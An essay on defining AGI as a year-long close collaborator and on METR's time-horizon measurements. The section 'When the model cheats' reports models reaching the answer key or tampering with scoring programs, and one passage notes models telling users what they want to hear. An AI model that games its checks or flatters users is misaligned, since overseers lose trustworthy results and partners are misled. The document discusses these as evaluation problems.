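Their proposed goal is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. The proposal rightly focuses on adaptation, which most job-like tests neglect, but it is less convincing as a way to avoid vagueness. They acknowledge that they leave "useful" undefined. They criticize OpenAI's definition because testing it would mean benchmarking an ever-growing set of tasks, but "any task humans can do" is an even larger set. Learning speed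 also means little until someone specifies what the system knew beforehand and how well it has to perform at the end.

The remaining option is to keep a definition of AGI and fix its settings before anyone sees the results. The best version Togelius can think of is a system that does about 90% of economically important tasks, excluding physical work, after minimal instruction and at a speed, cost and quality that can compete with an average professional. He rejects it because the list of important tasks keeps changing. If the list is frozen at January 2025, AGI will mean something else the next year, and if it includes all future tasks, nobody can ever test it. The first objection seems weaker than he suggests. Statisticians measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods that they update from time to time, and nobody concludes that inflation is meaningless. A dated definition of AGI would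 be less ambitious than the term suggests, but two people could still use it to settle a bet.

Fixing the settings doesn't guarantee agreement either. ARC Prize had a standard harness before it tested Sol or Astra, but OpenAI still objected that the harness held its models back. That objection was specific enough for Chollet to answer with a rule about which settings are allowed, which makes it a better kind of argument than one about whether a model is "really" intelligent. Aguilera Briones would also record who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies the result and who may revise it.

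### The case for keeping a vague word

Many useful words are vague. Toner gives love, justice and freedom as examples. She also doesn't object to "AGI-pilled", slang for expecting AI to become very powerful very soon, because its vagueness is part of its meaning. Her favourite definition of AGI, which begins "you know, the big AI thing", comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

The vague terms are also the most familiar. Todd finds that almost all search traffic goes to "AI" and "AGI", and that "transformative AI" has not caught on. By his figures, though, only about 10% of the public can say what the letters AGI stand for. Still, a newcomer who looks up "AGI" will find the debate, rather than the single paper they would find by looking up "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence".

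A commenter on *AGI is Here* passes on a better defence, an analogy from the philosopher Toby Ord. Some friends are walking up a mountain whose top is in cloud. The air grows misty until they can hardly see. There is no exact point at which they entered the cloud, but they don't need one to notice that it has become hard to see and to rope themselves together. In the same way, people could start taking precautions against powerful AI without agreeing on the day it became AGI.

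The analogy works when the precaution is easy and everyone can take it early, but not when a major obligation, such as a contract payment or a legal duty to stop, has to take effect at a particular moment. The walkers would then need to agree beforehand on how far they must be able to see and who checks.

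## What does the close-collaborator definition require?

The close-collaborator definition is an attempt to agree on such a point in advance. It counts a system as AGI if working with it on a project for about a year is functionally equivalent to working with a close human collaborator. Two people could still interpret almost every phrase in that definition differently.

### Where the definition comes from

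The wording has no established author. The closest published idea is "AGI time", which Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, describes in *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, an OpenAI podcast episode from April 2026. AGI time measures how long an AI can "mimic human thinking", in AGI seconds, minutes, hours or days. On the podcast, Bubeck only calls himself "a big fan" of the idea, although The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* reports that he "introduces" it, which might suggest that he invented it.

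According to Bubeck, the models of April 2026 could stand in for a researcher thinking for days, perhaps as long as a week, whereas those of two years earlier could stand in for a high-school student thinking for a few minutes. OpenAI wants to extend this to weeks and then months, but Bubeck doubts that anyone knows exactly how.

He also says that anyone looking at the trend would expect systems that can think for weeks within a year, and for years within two. These rough figures are consistent with each other. Going from about ten seconds to a week in four years is an increase of roughly 60,000 times, or about 16 times each year. At that rate, one week would become 16 weeks after a year and 256 weeks, almost five years, after two. However, the figures are one employee's impressions of his company's models, mostly from mathematics, whereas researchers who measure time horizons use fixed sets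 of tasks.

The close-collaborator definition picks one point on the AGI time scale and adds a shared project and a human partner to compare the system with. Bubeck sees the present form of collaboration with AI as a limitation. He compares working with ChatGPT to a professor supervising a student, who takes a problem away for a week and then comes back to discuss it. He thinks real breakthroughs will be very hard to make this way and will need an "automated researcher" that works alone for long periods. He might therefore see a good collaborator as only an intermediate stage.

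### Functional equivalence

The definition is functional, so the system only has to do a collaborator's job at least as well as a person would. It doesn't have to be conscious, have a body or seem human. It could write in a flat, mechanical style and never make small talk, as long as this didn't harm the work.

The philosopher Edward Feser, whom *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* quotes at length, objects that tests of this kind can't distinguish genuine intelligence from clever simulation. He is right, but a simulated colleague that finds a real mistake in the accounts still improves them. Because the definition ignores the difference, meeting it doesn't show whether a system understands its work or deserves moral consideration.

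*From Passive Tool to Socio-cognitive Teammate* (2025), a paper on AI in group learning, draws a similar line between "functional collaboration" and "phenomenological partnership", which would require inner experience. It accepts that the second may be impossible for a machine and recommends aiming for the first by breaking collaboration down into explicit parts, such as rules for taking turns and ways of giving constructive criticism. This may be a good way to build a collaborator, but it would be a poor test for one, because a system could follow all the rules and still be a bad partner. The close-collaborator definition avoids this problem by judging how the whole project goes.

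Judging the whole project also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A system with a poor memory might compensate by taking excellent notes, as forgetful people do. It would still lose points on an ability profile like the one Hendrycks and colleagues use.

The definition still has to specify what must be equal. Suppose two people could write a good report by spending 1,000 hours each. If one of them works with an AI instead, the report is just as good, but she spends 1,800 hours on it because she has to correct the AI's mistakes. Working with the AI is clearly worse, so a sensible definition would compare both the quality of the result and the human's effort. It would also need a limit on cost, since the basic wording has none.

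### A close collaborator

A collaborator shares responsibility for the work, unlike an assistant, who does what someone asks. *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), which draws on a literature review and interviews, identifies agency, interaction and adaptation as the defining properties of human-AI collaborative systems. A human colleague might show these by starting useful work without being asked, talking it over as it develops, and changing her approach as she learns more.

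The word "close" mostly raises the standard for how well the AI must adapt to the person it works with. After several months, a close colleague knows which of your hunches to distrust and how much detail you need before you'll believe a result. *From Passive Tool to Socio-cognitive Teammate* uses the term "mutual theory of mind" for something similar, in which the human and the AI each develop a working model of what the other can do and how it will behave.

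A system can be very useful without being a close collaborator in this sense. Ernest Ryu, then a mathematics professor at UCLA, spent more than 40 hours trying and failing to answer a 42-year-old question about an optimisation algorithm. He then worked on it with ChatGPT for 12 hours over three evenings and got a proof. Ryu chose the problem, corrected the model's mistakes and steered it towards approaches that seemed new to him. He guesses that the work would have taken about a month without ChatGPT, but he still did most of the deciding and checking that two close collaborators would share.

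How much the human may contribute depends on the purpose of the test. First Proof, which sets mathematical problems for AI systems, doesn't allow people to supply any mathematics. But according to the introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, some submissions seemed to come from weeklong dialogues that mathematicians had checked. People talk to their human colleagues too, so the close-collaborator definition allows such dialogues as long as the human doesn't have to contribute more than she would with a human partner.

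The definition also doesn't specify how good the human collaborator is. A student and a world expert would expect very different things from a collaborator. The most natural comparison is between the AI and someone its human partner could realistically have recruited for the same project, because that is the choice that partner would face.

Human collaborators also share the blame for mistakes. A mathematician who publishes a false proof damages her reputation, and a researcher on the OpenAI podcast argues that the person controlling an AI agent should take responsibility in the same way. If sharing the blame is part of a collaborator's job, even a very capable system might fail the definition. It seems better to leave accountability out of the definition, because whether an AI can be accountable depends on laws and institutions as well as on its abilities.

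### A year on a project

"A year" could mean calendar time or an amount of work. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, but a colleague who helps one day a week contributes only about 400 hours in a calendar year. The hours determine how much the system has to do, while the calendar time determines how long it has to remain useful as circumstances change. A strict version of the definition would require both a full work-year and a full calendar year.

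A year is a reasonable length for the project, though nothing special happens at exactly twelve months. Most plans change within a year, and a test that long is inconvenient but still possible. A six-month test would be easier to run but would reveal less.

The work must form a project as well as last a year. A project has an overall aim, and a discovery in the second month can change what is worth doing in the sixth. When "computer" was a job for people, someone who did one multiplication a minute would have finished 120,000 in a work-year. A phone can do the same calculations in less than a second, but this doesn't make it a collaborator, because each multiplication is a separate task.

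Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, gave a business example of this difference. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he claimed that AGI had already arrived, meaning an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, but he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. An app can succeed through one good idea and some luck, but building a company takes years of decisions that depend on earlier ones.

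The definition requires a body only if the project does. By contrast, *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* tracks robots' progress at hanging up cardigans and folding trousers. The simplest way to settle whether the AI needs a body is to include only projects that a human collaborator could do remotely, with other people handling any equipment. The AI could then help design a kitchen without having to fit the cupboards.

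### A year of research, step by step

Suppose an economist and her partner spend a year studying why some towns recovered faster than others after their largest factory closed. The table lists six moments from the project and shows how far a strong assistant could get with each.

| Month | What happens | Could a strong assistant do it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They choose this question over several others | It could suggest questions, but not take a share in the choice |
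| 3 | The wage records they planned to use turn out to be unsuitable | It could run the checks, but not decide when to give up |
| 8 | The partner remembers why they stopped using the wage records | Yes, if someone wrote down the reason |
| 9 | The partner disagrees with the economist about the main result | Only if she asks for criticism |
| 10 | The partner notices an error in the data while doing something else | Only if she asks for a check |
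| 12 | They finish the paper | It could draft and edit, but not judge whether the paper is ready |

Choosing a question involves more than thinking of one. In The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), a researcher points out that a geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, a real question but probably not an interesting one. The article reports that AI hasn't yet mastered choosing fruitful questions. But Bubeck says that OpenAI's models now produce questions good enough that people consider writing papers about them, though he gives no examples. Even if he is right, the economist needs a partner to help her decide which question deserves a year of work. That decision depends on what data she can get, what she is good at and whether a rival is about to publish.

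In month three, they discover that the government changed its definition of wages halfway through the period they are studying. An assistant could find the jump in the figures and try several corrections. After two months on the plan, it would be harder to accept that none of them will work. An assistant that only follows instructions might keep producing corrected tables for as long as she asked for them.

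By month eight, the statistics office has released a longer series of wage records, and the economist wants to try using wage data again. Her partner remembers that they dropped it because of the changed definition, which also affects the new series. An assistant could find this in the project notes if they explain the decision. If the notes contain only "dropped wage data", the assistant might encourage her to repeat two months of work. Good records can replace a good memory here, but someone has to recognize what will be worth recording.

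The disagreement in month nine is about a striking result that the economist wants to put in the title, though it depends on just three towns. The host of the OpenAI podcast remarks that current models often reinforce what people want to hear, and an assistant like that would help her write the title. A collaborator would object without being asked and keep objecting if she was merely annoyed. It would also have to back down if she had a good answer, because a partner who disagreed with everything would be no more useful than the agreeable assistant.

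In month ten, the partner is drawing a map for the paper and sees a town in the wrong county, because two towns with the same name were combined in the data. Bubeck says that agents inside OpenAI have found mistakes in published papers and supplied the correct answers, so current systems can find errors, but he doesn't say whether anyone had told them to look. People often find the worst mistakes by accident, when they know a project well enough to notice that something looks odd.

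Finishing also takes judgement. The pair have to cut a section that took six weeks to write and decide which remaining doubts they can accept. An assistant could do almost all of the writing, but the economist would have to decide alone whether to send the work off.

A human partner would get some of this wrong too. She might forget about the wage records or give in too easily over the title. Functional equivalence only requires the system to be about as helpful as she would be over the whole year. Current systems already combine several steps on shorter problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that algorithms sometimes formulate a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with little human help.

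The steps that an assistant handles badly require skills similar to those Arvind Narayanan hopes people will keep. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk published by AI as Normal Technology, he advises people to develop "agency and taste and judgment" to complement what AI can do. If people keep providing these, AI could transform research without ever meeting the close-collaborator definition.

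### Remote workers, geniuses and months-long projects

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the idea of a "drop-in remote worker" in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. This is an AI that a company could hire, brief and manage like a human who works online. A manager can still choose the aims and decide when to change the plan, so a system might do this job well and be little help to the economist in months one and nine. In other ways the job is harder than a collaborator's, because a remote worker has to deal with a whole organisation, including its software, its rules and colleagues who give conflicting instructions. A collaborator may only have to work well with one person.

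Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sets a much higher standard. According to Forward Future, he calls AGI "a marketing term" and prefers to talk of "a country of geniuses" in a data centre, with systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most subjects. Slides from a talk at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, list some of his other conditions. The AI has no physical body, runs as millions of copies and works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as humans would.

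The close-collaborator definition is about what one system can do for one person, so a single copy that worked at human speed and was as able as an ordinary good researcher could meet it. That system would fall far short of Amodei's description, which is more useful for understanding what AI could do to an economy or an army, because those effects depend heavily on the number of copies and their speed.

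The definition from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, comes closest to the close-collaborator definition on the length of the work. For the purposes of a briefing, METR's *AGI* defines the term as AI that "automates the vast majority of non-physical work" to an expert standard, including on complicated projects that take months. This definition specifies the range of work and the level of skill, which the close-collaborator definition leaves open. Automating a project also means doing it without a human partner, so a system that needed the economist to contribute half the ideas could be a good collaborator and still not meet METR's definition.

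### Is a collaborator in one field general?

The definition mentions only "a project", so an AI that was a superb partner in geometry and useless at everything else would satisfy it, though hardly anyone would call that AI general.

The definition therefore needs to specify a range of projects. METR's "vast majority of non-physical work" would work if someone turned it into a list. The human in the comparison would then change with the project, from a geometer to a tax lawyer to a film editor. A system that matched all of them would have a wider range of abilities than any single person. This is a demanding standard, but without something like it, the word "general" adds nothing to the definition.

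A weaker version would count a system as general if it could become a close collaborator in a new field with no more training than a capable person would need. This seems fairer to a system that starts without knowledge of a field such as tax law, and it directly tests the ability to adapt, but it would take longer to check.

According to R&D World, Greg Brockman of OpenAI expects AGI to be "jagged" but to reach a minimum standard on almost any intellectual task that people do at a computer. A system could meet that standard on each task and still do badly on a whole project. For example, it could write a competent letter, budget and questionnaire for a survey but run the survey badly because it didn't notice that it had promised something in the letter that the budget didn't cover.

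The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence doesn't exist in people or machines, because different problems need different abilities, which can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but aren't great at long-term planning. The close-collaborator definition doesn't depend on a single general ability, so it could still hold if she is right. Her example also suggests that a year-long project is a hard test, because the collaborator has to stick to a plan for months and still learn fast enough to know when to change it.

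### What if the system finishes in a day?

Functional equivalence means doing the job *at least* as well as a human collaborator, so a system doesn't have to take a year to qualify. The year describes how much a project would require of human partners, and a system that meets those requirements sooner has done better. At 100 times human speed, a 2,000-hour work-year would take 20 hours, and it would be absurd to refuse to call a system AGI because it finished the economist's paper by the next evening.

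Speed alone is weak evidence. Scientific American also describes a meeting where mathematicians tried to find questions that OpenAI's o4-mini model couldn't answer. They eventually found ten, but on other questions the model took minutes to do work that would take a human expert weeks or months. Taken literally, this would give o4-mini an AGI time of months, yet Bubeck puts the much stronger models of 2026 at about a week. This is probably because the meeting used self-contained questions, and a long calculation towards a known kind of answer is more like the phone's 120,000 multiplications than a research project.

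Some projects also can't go much faster. Bubeck mentions biology, where researchers have to wait for lab experiments. The economist would have to wait for the statistics office to publish its figures. On projects like these, even a very fast system would need to stay useful for months.

The definition also raises the question of what the human gets out of the year. Bubeck says the purpose of research is to understand things, and he worries that people who rely on AI will understand them less deeply. If the economist receives a finished paper the next day, she may not be able to defend it or build on it, whereas working with a human collaborator would have taught her a lot. This probably doesn't matter to a company that just wants a working drug, but it might matter to a university, and the definition would then have to count the human partner's understanding as part of the result.

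### Who decides what counts as close?

The mathematician Ken Ono, who took part in the o4-mini meeting, compared the model to a "strong collaborator". Another mathematician, Yang Hui He, said it was doing what a very good graduate student would do, and more. A collaborator and a student have different roles, and neither description was based on a year of work with the model.

People's judgements also depend on how a system behaves towards them. *From Passive Tool to Socio-cognitive Teammate* cites research in which users preferred AI collaborators that were considerate and let them contribute meaningfully over agents designed purely for performance. A pleasant system could therefore be rated above a more productive one. Gary Marcus warns of the "Eliza effect", the tendency to treat programs as if they had human abilities, which would also make people's judgements too generous.

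A year-long project makes some of these mistakes less likely, because a partner who was impressed by a lucky answer early on will probably notice if the system's later advice is bad. But she may also have grown fond of the system, so her opinion shouldn't be the only evidence. An examiner could check how many hours she spent correcting its work, how often it found a problem before she did, and whether outside experts thought the result was as good as a human pair would have produced. It would also be better to run the test with several partners who have different tastes.

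This still leaves some room for judgement, as does examining a doctoral thesis. Universities deal with that by appointing more than one examiner and agreeing on the standard beforehand, and they still award degrees despite occasional disputes about borderline candidates.

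## How is the length of a task measured?

Applying the close-collaborator definition requires knowing how much human work a task involves. The usual way to measure this is to time people doing the task. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, based a definition of AGI on this idea in 2023, and METR later turned a narrower version of it into a measurement.

### Ngo's t-AGI

Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, requires a t-AGI to beat most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each, and he gives examples for several values of *t*:

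| *t* | Tasks the system would have to do better than most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answer trivia questions, recognise objects, spot ungrammatical sentences |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text or video, blur part of a photo |
| 1 hour | Sit exams, write short articles, diagnose patients, run errands online |
| 1 day | Negotiate business deals, develop new apps, review scientific papers |
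| 1 month | Found a startup, supervise large projects, make scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

The scale stops at a year because Ngo thinks people can almost always split longer projects into parts. One commenter objected that learning a profession such as surgery takes more than a year, so a 1-year AGI might be unable to enter a profession that didn't exist when its developers trained it.

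A 1-year AGI would need more breadth and skill than a close collaborator, which only needs to be about as good as one human colleague. But Ngo's definition doesn't involve a partner, so a system could qualify without being any good at working with people.

Ngo also defines a (t,n)-AGI as a system that beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. By "superintelligence" he usually means a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would beat all of humanity working together for a year, or about 16 trillion hours of labour. A (1 year, 1)-AGI is a stricter standard than a 1-year AGI, because it has to beat *any* person rather than most experts.

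Another commenter asked how much the experts may know beforehand. The physicist Edward Witten could answer many questions about string theory in a second, but only because he has studied it for decades. Ngo replied that it would be unfair to pick questions that one expert has spent years on. But if the task is to spend a month researching a new kind of sensor, what is learned during the month is part of the task, and the system would have to be a 1-month AGI. A year-long project should presumably work the same way, so the system would have to learn whatever a new partner would learn on the job.

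### How Ngo's predictions turned out

Ngo thought that by the end of 2025 AI would more likely than not be able to design, code and distribute whole apps without help, except the most complex ones. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls that by late 2025 Anthropic said Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an app like Slack, the office messaging program. Ngo's prediction looks mostly right, though this evidence is the company's own claim and doesn't cover distribution.

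Ngo was too optimistic about short tasks. He expected AI to beat any human at any computer task that a typical office worker can do in ten minutes, but Todd's early-2026 list of AI failures still included simple web navigation. He was right that the best humans would still be better at sticking to a plan for several days. Other predictions are hard to score. For example, he predicted "award-winning short stories" but didn't say which award. Ngo expected other people to apply different standards, so he added nine months to his real guess, which was about two years for most of the list.

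In the comments he also guessed that *t* would grow tenfold every 18 months, which means doubling about every five and a half months. At that rate, systems would stay coherent over several days by about 2029 or 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that growth would start slowly and then accelerate, partly because AI would speed up AI research. Growth in METR's measurements has accelerated since then, as Kokotajlo expected, but METR mostly measures performance on software tasks, while t-AGI covers most cognitive tasks.

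### Working time, calendar time and running time

In Ngo's framework, *t* limits only the human's time, and the AI has no time limit. METR's time horizons also measure a task's length in human working time, which is easy to confuse with two other quantities.

Task length is measured in the hours a person would spend working, not in calendar time. A system with a 16-hour horizon can therefore handle two days of a person's work. A work-year has only about 2,000 hours (50 weeks of 40 hours), so comparing a horizon with the 8,760 hours in a calendar year would make the target more than four times too long. Even a 2,000-hour horizon wouldn't show that a system could stay useful for a calendar year, because ten hours of work spread over three months still count as ten hours.

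The other quantity is the model's own running time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps and have less to look up. A long run is weak evidence of a long horizon. Anthropic's 30-hour figure is how long Claude ran, and a person might have needed much more or less time to build the same app. METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was only about five hours.

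### METR's method

According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR chose length as its measure of difficulty because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step. The original task suite combined 66 very short tasks with two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the short tasks as single steps in a software developer's work that take one to 30 seconds, while RE-Bench gives experts eight hours to make progress on a problem. This range lets METR put GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same chart as models that write complex programs.

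Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR tries to choose tasks that are hard to divide among several people, such as debugging a system where each fix reveals another fault. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

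METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as possible. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports about four human attempts per task. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four hours, the task's length is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4).

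Next, METR connects the AI model to a harness, tests the set-up on a few practice tasks, and has the model make six independent attempts at each task in the main suite. The original study used about eight attempts per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Software and human reviewers check the runs for cheating.

The result is a long list of successes and failures. METR fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones:

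p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half. Each time the task doubles in length, the odds of success shrink by the same factor. As *How to game the METR plot* explains, fitting the curve gives both *h* and *b*. To find a horizon at another reliability level, such as 80%, METR reads off the task length at which the curve crosses that level.

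A 50% horizon of two hours could mean that a model always succeeds at half of all two-hour tasks, or that it succeeds half the time at each of them. METR finds that actual performance is between the two. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### The latest readings

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as of October 2026. The table adds METR's May reading for Claude Mythos Preview. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

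| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |

The choice of reliability level affects which model seems to be the big advance. Opus 4.6 had twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2, but their 80% horizons were almost the same. Mythos Preview then raised the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2.7. The intervals are wide enough that some of these differences could be noise.

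"At least 16 hours" is a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. A month earlier, Lee (2026) had warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete.

METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon, like METR's usual headline figure, the horizon is about 40 hours, or a fiftieth of a work-year.

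METR also plots each model's horizon against its release date to estimate the doubling time. The estimates depend on the period and the task suite:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019, original paper | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Models since 2019, 26 models to spring 2026 | 188 days | 3.8 times |
| Models since 2023, original suite | 165 days | 4.6 times |
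| Models since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Models since 2023, data to spring 2026 | 129 days | 7.1 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The first figure is from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the two from spring 2026 are METR's estimates as quoted by Poleg, and the last is from Faisal. The comparison of the two suites is from METR (2026). All the figures show exponential growth, but the fastest implies three times as much growth per year as the slowest.

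### What the curve implies for a year of work

The two readings for Mythos Preview are enough to draw its whole curve if one treats "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16. This arithmetic is only illustrative, since METR has not measured success on year-long tasks and does not publish a 99% horizon.

At 80% success, the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of four is 1.386. The 80% horizon of 3.1 hours is 2.37 doublings below 16 hours. Dividing 1.386 by 2.37 gives *b* ≈ 0.585, which means that each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. The formula then gives these chances of success:

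| Length of task in human work | Hours | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 | 91% |
| One working day | 8 | 64% |
| One working week | 40 | 32% |
| One working month | 167 | 12% |
| One work-year | 2,000 | 1.7% |

On the same curve, the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises, to about 71 minutes at 90%, 29 minutes at 95% and four minutes at 99%. A system that completes half of all two-day tasks might therefore be trustworthy without supervision only on tasks that take about four minutes.

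These figures depend heavily on the estimate of the 50% horizon. Suppose the true 50% horizon were 32 hours, which METR's lower bound allows, and the 80% horizon stayed the same. The curve would be flatter, the chance of success on a 2,000-hour task would rise to about 8%, and the 99% horizon would fall to less than a minute. Underestimating the 50% horizon can therefore make a model look worse at long tasks and better at short ones than it is.

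A system with a 40-hour horizon and the original slope would have about a 3.5% chance of completing a task that takes a work-year. The horizon would have to double about five and a half more times for that chance to reach 50%. How soon that might happen depends on whether the trend continues.

The 1.7% figure is also not the chance that Mythos Preview could be a close collaborator for a year. In METR's tests, the model works alone from a single set of instructions, whereas a collaborator can ask questions and has a partner who notices some of its mistakes. People fail at year-long projects too, so 100% success is the wrong standard.

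### Why not demand 99%?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls a 50% success rate a low bar and argues that a chart based on it shows nothing about reliability, which he sees as the main problem with current AI. He also notes the lack of data at 95% or 99%.

METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes human times harder to measure well. Faulty tasks would also matter much more. If one task in 50 had a scoring program that rejected correct answers, even a perfect system would score only 98%. METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike.

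This is a good reason not to publish a 99% horizon, but Marcus is right that users often need one. The success rate a user needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone can find it. A researcher looking for a proof can use a system that succeeds half the time if checking a proof is quick. A company using a system to run its payroll would want far better than 99%.

### How good are the measurements?

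The measure is weakest for long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. A work-year is 250 times as long as an eight-hour task. When a model can do nearly all of the tasks, the few remaining ones determine where its curve crosses 50%, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from five to 60 hours.

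Many of the human times are also estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of tasks, METR had no valid time from the people it hired, often because too few succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human sample is very small and biased towards METR's own peers. Even an accurate measurement depends on who does the work. METR thinks its contractors probably take longer than someone who does similar work every day, because they are new to each task.

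The formula assumes that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption, estimated the relationship from the data, and found that difficulty barely increased between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The assumption held up fairly well outside the two-to-30-minute range, but their data can't show whether it still holds for tasks of hundreds of hours.

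*How to game the METR plot* claims that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves just one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the exponential growth. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates to calculate a horizon, so the formula can't produce exponential growth over time by itself. The claim is more convincing as a warning about small samples, since one extra success on a long task can move the horizon a lot.

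A model's measured horizon can also change while the model stays the same. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, puts Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 50 minutes. The new suite raised that estimate by 11% in January, but by October it was back to about 4.9 hours. The new suite also raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made progress look faster.

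Part of the later fall came from a correction on 3 March 2026, when METR fixed a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours in February to about 12 hours and raised its 80% horizon from 63 minutes to 70, so the corrected curve was steeper.

### When the model cheats

The largest discrepancy came from cheating. A model can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for example by finding the answer key or tampering with the program that checks its work. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Another way of handling those runs gave 71 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

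The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the scoring rule makes as much difference as 16 months of progress.

The strictest rule seems best for the close-collaborator definition. A colleague who faked her results would be worse than one who admitted she was stuck, because her partner might build on the fake results for months. Some cases are less clear, such as when a model finds a shortcut that the instructions didn't forbid, and an examiner would have to decide how to treat these before the test.

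### From test tasks to ordinary work

METR calls its tasks "cleaner" than most paid work. Witkin lists several differences that METR acknowledges: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry heavy penalties for mistakes. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they performed substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

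OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives comparable figures for the company's own research. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. The curve for Mythos Preview, an older model from another company, predicts about 80% success on a three-hour task and 70% on a six-hour one.

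The kind of work also mattered a lot. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A task's length is therefore not enough to predict whether an agent can do it.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for work at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons he extrapolates from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. His OpenAI figure already partly allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

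Some of this gap probably comes from how people estimate human time. A researcher who knows the code might finish in 20 minutes what takes METR's contractor two hours, so the same task would count as much shorter at OpenAI. Naam cites an estimate that this could explain a factor of up to ten, which leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. He also compares real work with an extrapolation rather than a METR measurement of the same models. His exact ratios are therefore doubtful, but OpenAI's success rates alone are a good reason not to apply METR's horizons directly to office work.

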